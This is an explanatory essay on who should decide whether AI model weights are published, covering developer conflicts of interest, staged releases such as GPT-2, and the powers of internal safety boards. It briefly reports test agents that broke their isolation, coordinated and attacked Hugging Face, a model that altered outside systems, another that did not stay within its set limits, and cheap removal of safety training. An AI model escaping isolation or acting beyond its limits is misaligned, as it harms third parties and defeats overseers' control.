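# Who should decide whether an AI model's weights are released

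## What is a weight release decision, and who makes it now?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the multipliers, and anyone who has them can run the model with a modest amount of code. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI built in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model of 2026, fill about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026).

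A weight release decision is the choice of whether to let anyone download a model's weights. Releasing them makes the model open-weight, even if the developer doesn't also publish the training data and code, and usually it doesn't. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in 2026, and Tom's Hardware noted that none came with the account of the training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests. In most places the developer alone chooses between the two.

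### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, block people who misuse it, fix a faulty safeguard or shut down the service. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses these controls over every downloaded copy. The new holder can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples), remove its safeguards, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to software tools and share the result without the developer's knowledge.

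Removing a model's safeguards costs little. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test before release is therefore limited evidence of how safe the versions that others make from the model will be. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can notice the attack and end the access.

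In exchange, users can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to a language that its developer neglected, repeat one another's experiments and inspect the model without asking a company for permission. Not everyone can run the largest models themselves. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3, for example, lists 64 or more specialised chips. But hosting companies can run such a model for paying customers, so people who can't afford the hardware can still use it.

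### Five powers over a release

Release authority is the power to permit, forbid, delay or attach conditions to a release. Commentators often write that a body "reviews" or "oversees" releases without making clear which power it has. A body that decides can order a release or refuse it, while the holder of a veto can only stop one. The power to delay affects only the date, and the power to set conditions affects only the terms, for instance by requiring a further test or the removal of a dangerous ability. An adviser has none of these powers, and the decision-maker may ignore the advice.

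The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a policy that involves several of these powers, all held within the company. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company published a risk framework in December 2026 with conditions for future releases. According to Inc. Russia, the framework has three levels, and DeepSeek will compare each new model with its rivals in four areas of danger: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. A model weaker than the best open ones can be released after standard checks. One that equals or beats the best open models, but trails the best closed ones, needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, which can therefore veto the release. If a model matches the best closed systems in even one area,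 DeepSeek must establish a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. If it cannot, it may postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. DeepSeek will judge hosted access separately, so it may still offer a model whose weights it withholds.

### Why the decision falls to the developer

Developers hold this authority by default, because in most places publishing weights needs no permission. A company can release a model by uploading the files to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Government review, where it exists, may not cover open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

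Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can release them. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, so the company no longer controlled when they became public. Whoever has authority over a release, inside the company or outside it, can use it only if the developer keeps the weights secure until the decision is made.

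### GPT-2, the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but published only a small version with 124 million weights. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

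In May OpenAI called its approach "staged release", published a version with 355 million weights and shared the two larger sizes with selected partners in AI and security research. It said it had considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the model, what uses had already appeared and what outside experts thought. In August it published a version with 774 million weights. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Four universities and institutes were studying the model's risks, and OpenAI said their findings could still change its plan to publish the full-size model.

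OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, citing mixed evidence. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

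In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models among partners, was likely to become a foundation of responsible publication. It offered its nine-month staged release as a test case for later developers. Other researchers disagreed about the delay, and MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some saw it as a sensible precaution and others as a publicity stunt. The low level of misuse does not settle the argument, because it would be expected both if the delay had worked and if the model had never been very dangerous.

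OpenAI made the release decision and imposed the delay on itself. Its partners gave advice, but none held a veto. An individual who had trained a replica faced the same choice and announced in *Addendum* a decision not to publish it, thanking the people whose arguments had helped. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who receives early access, partly so that auditors could report unflattering findings without fear of losing that access. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would no longer choose who got it early.

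### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2019 the worry was spam and fake news. The question is more pressing now because the most capable closed models can find and exploit flaws in software, and open models are a few months behind them. The research organisation Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since a closed model reached the level of today's best open one. Its overview page, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months as of October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

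*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, using a different index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A rule that bound only American developers would therefore not have covered the most capable open model.

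These estimates probably understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. The lag also differs by skill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and found it four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model on cyber at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put its successor,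 GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so it is unclear whether the cyber gap is still closing.

Even a lagging model can do damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but not yet delivered to users. The lag also limits what a developer can achieve by withholding its weights, because somebody else may publish an equivalent model within a few months.

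### Six tests for a decider

Several kinds of organization could take over or share the decision, each with different weaknesses. Toh and Jain observe that developers classify their own models quickly but without independent verification, while regulators who set thresholds in law have authority but work slowly and coarsely. The six tests in the table allow a more exact comparison, and the last column applies them to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2.

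| Test | Question | OpenAI and GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can the body judge what the model can do, and what others could turn it into? | Strong on the model itself; outside partners studied misuse |
| Independence | Is the body free of any stake in the outcome? | No, OpenAI judged its own model |
| Legitimacy | Do the people who live with the result have reason to accept the body's authority? | OpenAI published its reasons, but nobody outside had given it a mandate |
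| Speed | Can the body answer while the answer still matters? | Nine months, during which others replicated the model |
| Enforceability | Can the body make its decision hold? | Yes for its own files, no for replicas |
| Territorial reach | How many of the world's developers does the decision bind? | One |

It is hard to do well on all six at once. Serious study of a model's effects on society takes weeks or months and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A six-month review may end after a rival has published an equally capable model. Expertise and independence also conflict, because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that made it. More staff would not fully solve these problems. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that even experts lack good evidence on the effects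 of different kinds of access, and that with no international consensus, countries are likely to undercut one another's rules.

### The two errors and who pays for them

Any authority can wrongly release a model or wrongly withhold one. A wrong release mostly harms those who had no part in the decision, such as a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with a modified copy. The victims may be anywhere, and the danger has no end date because nobody can recall the files. Kembery and colleagues add that once copies circulate, governments and developers can no longer see who is using the model or for what, so they have less information when they judge the next risk.

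Wrongly refusing to release a model's weights hurts people who are harder to identify. Kembery and colleagues mention speakers of languages that the developer serves badly, who cannot adapt the model themselves, and safety researchers, who need deep access for their work. They also warn that restriction can concentrate power over AI in a few hands. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this the greater risk at present and describes the risk as harm to innovation and liberty if government favours one kind of model over another.

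The usual argument for caution is that a developer can release withheld weights later but can never take a release back. This is a strong reason to hesitate when the possible harm is catastrophic, but it is weaker as a general rule because delay also causes permanent losses. For example, safety research that would have been useful on this year's models may come too late for next year's.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source software project Drupal, would put the burden of proof on the government that wants to block a release. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that the government must show both that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools already do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the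 first requirement, though he expected one to in time. A national authority could be right about a model's danger and still fail the second requirement if a developer abroad was about to publish an equivalent.

Some developers try to reduce the harm from both errors by releasing models in stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) commits the company, which publishes open models itself, to choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" and to using staged releases while defences improve. Each stage that publishes weights is as permanent as a full release, but staging lets a developer observe how a weaker model is used before publishing a stronger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

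## What conflicts of interest does a developer have when it decides alone?

A company that promises to be as open as the evidence supports, as Thinking Machines Lab does, still weighs the evidence itself. It has a conflict of interest because its financial stake in the outcome could bias its judgment. Having a conflict of interest does not imply bad faith. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict and should step aside, even if she would rule fairly.

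Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers rarely have to let someone else decide, and that no shared standard guides their judgment. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls publishing the weights a business decision, separate from the duty to make a model safe. Sometimes the conflict is within one job, because the same person judges how dangerous a model is and promotes the company's models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* names the Chief AI Officer as one of two key decision-makers on how dangerous the company's Muse Spark model was. When Meta launched a later version, that officer, Alexandr Wang, called it the biggest jump yet in performance, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

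### What each choice earns

A developer can benefit commercially from publishing its weights. When Meta opened its Llama models, it had no large cloud business through which to sell AI to other companies, as Microsoft and Google did. According to NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*, Meta hoped that companies without AI of their own would build on Llama, giving it the kind of influence that Google has over the phone industry through Android. By July 2024, companies and individuals had downloaded Llama models 300 million times. Chavez (2026) found in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 disclosed cases in which a state-backed language model project outside the United States and China had built on an existing open model.

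Release can also win the trust of customers who would not send their data to an unfamiliar company. It may help the developer recruit researchers who want other people to use their work. A free model also takes sales from rivals that charge for theirs. Part of that last gain is only a transfer from those rivals, so it can make release more attractive to the developer without making it better for society.

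Withholding the weights protects a different source of income. Only the developer can sell access to the model, so nobody can undercut its price. Withholding also makes the model harder to imitate through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Hosted models can be distilled too, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against it. But a company that hosts its model can at least block accounts that seem to be copying it.

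### Two invented examples

The figures in these two examples are invented, and "society" includes the developer.

In example A, a developer would earn $200 million by releasing a model and nothing by withholding it. The release would give society $500 million in total benefits but cause $1 billion of expected harm. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so this could be a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The developer would bear 5% of the harm, for instance through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

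In example B, withholding the model earns the developer $300 million in fees for hosted access and gives society $800 million in all. Releasing it would earn the developer $50 million, because other companies would host the model for less. Release would give society $2 billion in benefits and cause $100 million in expected harm, of which the developer would again bear 5%.

| Invented figures, $ million | A: release | A: withhold | B: release | B: withhold |
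|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | 200 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Developer's share of the harm | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Developer's net result** | **150** | **0** | **45** | **300** |
| Benefit to society | 500 | 0 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Society's net result** | **−500** | **0** | **1,900** | **800** |

The developer in example A releases the model and gains $150 million, while society loses $500 million. The developer in example B withholds its model, and society misses out on $1.1 billion. Each developer knows every figure in the table and, without lying or miscalculating, chooses what is best for itself.

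Let *e* be the extra money the developer earns by releasing the model instead of withholding it, *B* the extra benefit to society, *H* the expected harm and *s* the share of the harm that the developer bears. In general, the developer profits from release if *e* > *sH*, and society gains if *B* > *H*. When a release brings some benefit, these two tests are sure to agree only if the developer's share of the benefit, *e*/*B*, equals its share of the harm. If its share of the benefit is larger, the developer will release some models that it should withhold, and if it is smaller, the developer will withhold some that it should release.

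In example A, the developer captures 40% of the benefit but bears only 5% of the harm. It would release the model as long as the expected harm stayed below $4 billion, eight times the benefit. In example B, release would cost the developer $250 million in lost earnings, so it would withhold even a harmless model.

Example B also shows why it is hard to judge a company's stated reasons. The developer could truthfully say that release would cause $100 million of expected harm, even though it would have withheld the model anyway for commercial reasons. An outsider can tell a safety reason from a commercial one when the two favor different decisions. When they favor the same decision, it helps to check whether the company gathered evidence it would have needed only to assess safety.

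### Meta's path from Llama to Muse Spark

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw little conflict between releasing models openly and the company's interests. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so he argued that releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to models, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. He also expected open models to be safer than closed ones because, if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and companies with more computing power could restrain bad actors.

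By the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was more cautious about releasing weights, on both commercial and safety grounds. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that new safety concerns meant Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source," Fortune (2025) reported. On an earnings call the same day he said that his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had always kept some models closed. But according to the Bengali news site Bongshomoy, he also said that some models were becoming too large for many others to use, and that Meta was considering whether sharing them would be helpful or would mainly assist competitors. He then raised safety as a separate concern. Because he gave commercial and safety reasons together, the timing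 doesn't show which mattered more.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a hosted model, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described as the company's first without open weights. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*, it belonged to a new generation of models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. But Meta also had a safety reason to keep it closed, because its own tests could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. Meta rated this risk "high" and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" only after adding refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users. Wang said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", as Chavez reports.

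This safety reason is a serious one, because neither the refusals nor the monitoring would have constrained someone who downloaded the weights. But the evidence for it is incomplete, because Meta did not test what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model. Meta explained that it had assumed users would not have access to the weights. Its assessment therefore covered the model's use in Meta AI, its own assistant, but not the full danger of an open release.

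The same report compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the practical steps involved in chemical and biological attacks. The best of the three scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56.3 against 50.0), the same on carrying out an operation (92.0), and lower on chemical threats (53.3 against 66.7). If a similar open model was already available, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added less danger than the "high" rating suggests, at least in biology. The scores make a commercial explanation for withholding the model more plausible, though they do not show that Meta was wrong to withhold it.

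### Meta's return to open releases

In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark, and said it would also open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. According to *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, 2026), he also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta had commercial motives too, since its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness would set it apart from them and give it a political argument for government support.

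Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a computer with a single graphics card, so it posed little threat to Meta's paid business and was presumably less dangerous than the company's larger models. Because both considerations favoured release, it is hard to tell from this release which motive prevailed.

Muse Spark 1.2 is a better test because the original Muse Spark had been judged unsuitable for release only months before. By the time Meta released the weights of 1.2 in October, it had launched two stronger models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. In September it had not decided whether to publish the weights of 1.3. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta kept Muse Wonder hosted and again could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards.

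Muse Spark Open, the published version, is based on 1.2 with extra safety training, according to the news site Arab48. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said that the model had met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework. At launch, Meta published a model card with detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", which meant the report would come after the weights could no longer be recalled.

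Meta may have released the model because the extra training made it safe enough, or because the company now had better models to sell, which made exclusive access to this one less valuable. Wang gave both kinds of reason when he said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed on grounds of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

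Testing whether attackers can remove the extra safety training could help separate these explanations, as could watching what Meta does with its older models. If attackers can remove the training, it cannot explain why a model from this family became safe to publish. A company guided by revenue would tend to release each model's weights once it had a better model to sell, while one guided by safety would keep some old models closed for as long as they remained dangerous.

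A developer can publish weights and still protect some of its income. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before they sell access to the model through their own services. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* contrasts this with DeepSeek's permissive licences, which set no revenue limit. Such a limit reduces the income a developer loses by releasing a useful model, so the developer has less incentive to withhold it. The limit doesn't reduce misuse, because an attacker has no reason to respect the licence.

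### Alibaba and Zhipu

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) summarises Chinese media reports from January 2026 of a disagreement within the company. The technical team wanted to release the weights in full, while management cared more about revenue from hosted access. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

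The commercial reason is easy to identify in this account because no one reportedly argued about safety. If the account is right, Alibaba's managers faced something like example B. The engineers had interests too, since a widely used open model builds its makers' reputations, so their preference for openness was not an independent judgment of what was good for society. The dispute did not end Alibaba's open releases. By August, Reuters was listing a later model, Qwen3.8-Max, among the leading open-weight models.

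Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, moved in the opposite direction. It kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview that the company had realised it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosted access and partnerships. He added that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because otherwise "people just don't accept your API" (its hosted service).

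These reasons are openly commercial, but Zhipu also had a safety argument. A senior engineer at the company told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of the most advanced Chinese models changed little. The engineer said that most people lacked the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which had enough computing power, already had stronger models.

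The engineer may be right about threats to China as a state, but the argument leaves out smaller attacks and victims abroad. An attacker can rent access to the hardware, and Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 built the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI later reported. The argument also supports a choice Zhipu had already made for business reasons. That doesn't make it false, but a company in this position has little incentive to look for the argument's weaknesses.

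### Do knowledge, reputation and liability correct the bias?

A developer can reply that it knows its model better than anyone else does, and that it would suffer if it released something dangerous. OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, which it had delayed for more safety tests, is good evidence for the first claim. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Even with OpenAI's own training tools, the model did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the fine-tuned model on most of the biological tests. An outside reviewer without those tools might have missed a danger that OpenAI would have found.

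But a developer chooses whether to run these tests, and it judges the results by its own standard. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The developer also influences when others learn what it knows. In a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy notes that Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it began offering the model to developers. Knowledge alone does not remove a conflict of interest, since both developers in the invented examples had one despite knowing all the figures.

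Concern for its reputation can make a developer cautious if the public would blame it for an attack. It can also encourage release, as it did at Zhipu, where leaders saw openness as a way to become famous and trusted. But blame may be hard to assign. People made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, and an attacker could use one without anyone learning which model it was. A developer that wrongly withholds a model is even less likely to be blamed, because few people can point to a specific benefit they never received.

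In example A, the developer would stop preferring release if it were legally liable for more than 20% of the harm, because its share would then exceed the $200 million it stood to earn. In practice, a victim would have to trace the attack to a particular model, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The reasons that Meta, Alibaba and Zhipu reportedly gave for the decisions described here also do not include liability.

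Greater liability would make the problem in example B worse by giving the developer even more reason to withhold the model. If the developer bore all of the harm, release would leave it with a loss of $50 million instead of a gain of $45 million. A government could instead pay the developer to release the model. At the original 5% share of the harm, the payment would have to exceed $255 million. In example A, however, the same offer would strengthen the developer's reason to publish a harmful model. To choose between a penalty and a payment, the government would need a good estimate of the model's benefits and dangers, and the developer has much of the information needed to make one.

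## Can a company's board or safety team stop a release?

A developer's staff see the test results while the weights are still secret, and its directors can order the company to wait. Internal bodies therefore have expertise and can act quickly, but their independence is weaker because the people whose plans they might block often appoint them, pay them or sit beside them on the board.

Many large developers have published rules for these bodies to apply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the rules as nested if-then commitments, in which a company must apply a safeguard it chose in advance if tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold of danger. Crossing a low threshold might limit the model to verified users, while crossing a high one might rule out public release, as it did for Mythos, which Anthropic held back because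 of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

These commitments remain largely untested, and Zhang doubts that anyone can say whether companies would keep them under pressure. They also depend on tests that may not give a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive evaluations could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. When the tests are inconclusive, the commitments don't determine whether to release the model, and the decision depends on who has final authority.

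### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of people who work for the company. Its duties come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the group determines which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. But under the framework's April 2025 version, the group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone they designate makes the decision.

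The group's role now looks less certain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so the group may not review every decision. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and EU rules. According to Not For Private Gain, this is the policy that OpenAI can be penalized in California for breaching, but it does not assign the group its responsibilities. If so, the group's say over releases depends mainly on OpenAI keeping its own promise.

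An advisory group also needs staff to supply its evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The committee that can say no

OpenAI's board has a stronger body, the Safety and Security Committee. Its present powers come from a dispute over the company's structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later created a business to raise money. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object if certain conditions were met.

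*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) says that OpenAI's safety committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit, not to the business. A memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also requires the business to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On those matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

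This rule addresses the conflict of interest directly. In example A of the previous section, directors bound by OpenAI's conditions would have to ignore the $200 million in earnings and stop the harmful release. The rule does less to get the useful model in example B released, because a committee with only a veto cannot order a release.

The non-profit's board gave the committee its authority in a written resolution of September 2024 and can presumably change that authority. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's powers, but OpenAI does not need the attorney general's consent. According to Not For Private Gain, every member of the non-profit's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of the business as of September 2026. The directors of the business could therefore narrow the powers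 of the committee meant to restrain it.

The conditions are meant to loosen this tie. Kolter may attend the business's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. By late October 2026, at least one other director was to serve only on the non-profit's board. In September, OpenAI had not yet named anyone. In July, it had added two directors to both boards, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

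Neither state's document mentions open weights. The committee's power to halt "the release of models" is broad enough to cover them, but the committee would have to use it before the weights were put online.

### What OpenAI's committee has done

Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the committee can affect a release date, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

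OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for its work. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up income from a finished model. It is weaker evidence that the committee has power, because OpenAI presented the choice as the company's own and did not describe any body overruling its managers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, since its models had caused a serious incident two months earlier.

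In July, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on the model repository Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

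The episode did not involve a release, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. It is still relevant to open weights because a committee can act only on what employees notice and report. If similar warnings had concerned a model that OpenAI was about to publish, a report that reached the committee a week late would have been useless.

The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which did not set out safeguards for models at its "critical" level of danger. OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it rated GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, critical for cyberattacks before making the update. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

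All these cases concern hosted models or models still inside the company, which OpenAI protects partly with isolated test environments and monitoring. Those protections would not cover published weights, so the committee could be wrong to approve a model for download even if it was right to approve it for hosted access. The Safety Advisory Group has reviewed at least one open release, the gpt-oss models of 2025.

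### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside the company's management. Its trustees own no shares in the company but can elect a majority of the directors. They can change who decides about releases, but they cannot veto a particular release. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, is more directly involved in each decision. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

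In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge lasted only as long as the company chose to keep it, though outsiders had sometimes treated it as a fixed limit. Anthropic offers its Claude models as a hosted service, so its officer and trustees have had little occasion to decide whether to publish weights.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assigns similar reviews to internal councils, which get their authority from the management whose plans they review. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models but keeps its more capable Gemini models hosted, so the councils review both kinds of release.

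Meta has promised that its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for open releases, but managers such as the Chief AI Officer would apply them. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. DeepSeek's framework goes further on paper, because it requires the company's ethics committee to approve certain open releases individually.

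### A veto that a partner ignored

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major new models before either company tried them on the public. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. A former OpenAI employee described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied the account, then confirmed it.

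The board's formal power made no difference because nobody asked the board to use it. Microsoft could at least have ended the test at any time, because the model was hosted. If a partner with a copy of the weights published them without asking the board, the board could only complain afterwards. An internal veto over open weights needs to bind every company and employee with access to the files, which is simplest if few people have access.

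### Thinking Machines Lab's stages

Thinking Machines Lab's published procedure calls for widening access to a model in stages and does not rely on a committee. Each expansion depends on evidence from the model's use so far and on how well society has prepared its defences. The table lists the stages in the order the company discusses them.

| Access | Who gets it | Purpose | Can the developer withdraw it? |
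|---|---|---|---|
| Early hosted use | Selected defenders | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | Yes |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Learn how its safeguards fail | Only if the researchers have no copy |
| Monitored hosted use | The public | Observe misuse while controls are still in place | Yes |
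| Open weights | Everyone | Let people run and change the model themselves | No |

The company may stop at hosted fine-tuning rather than proceed automatically to the last row. It may also reopen an earlier decision. A model too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once defenders have patched the systems it can attack.

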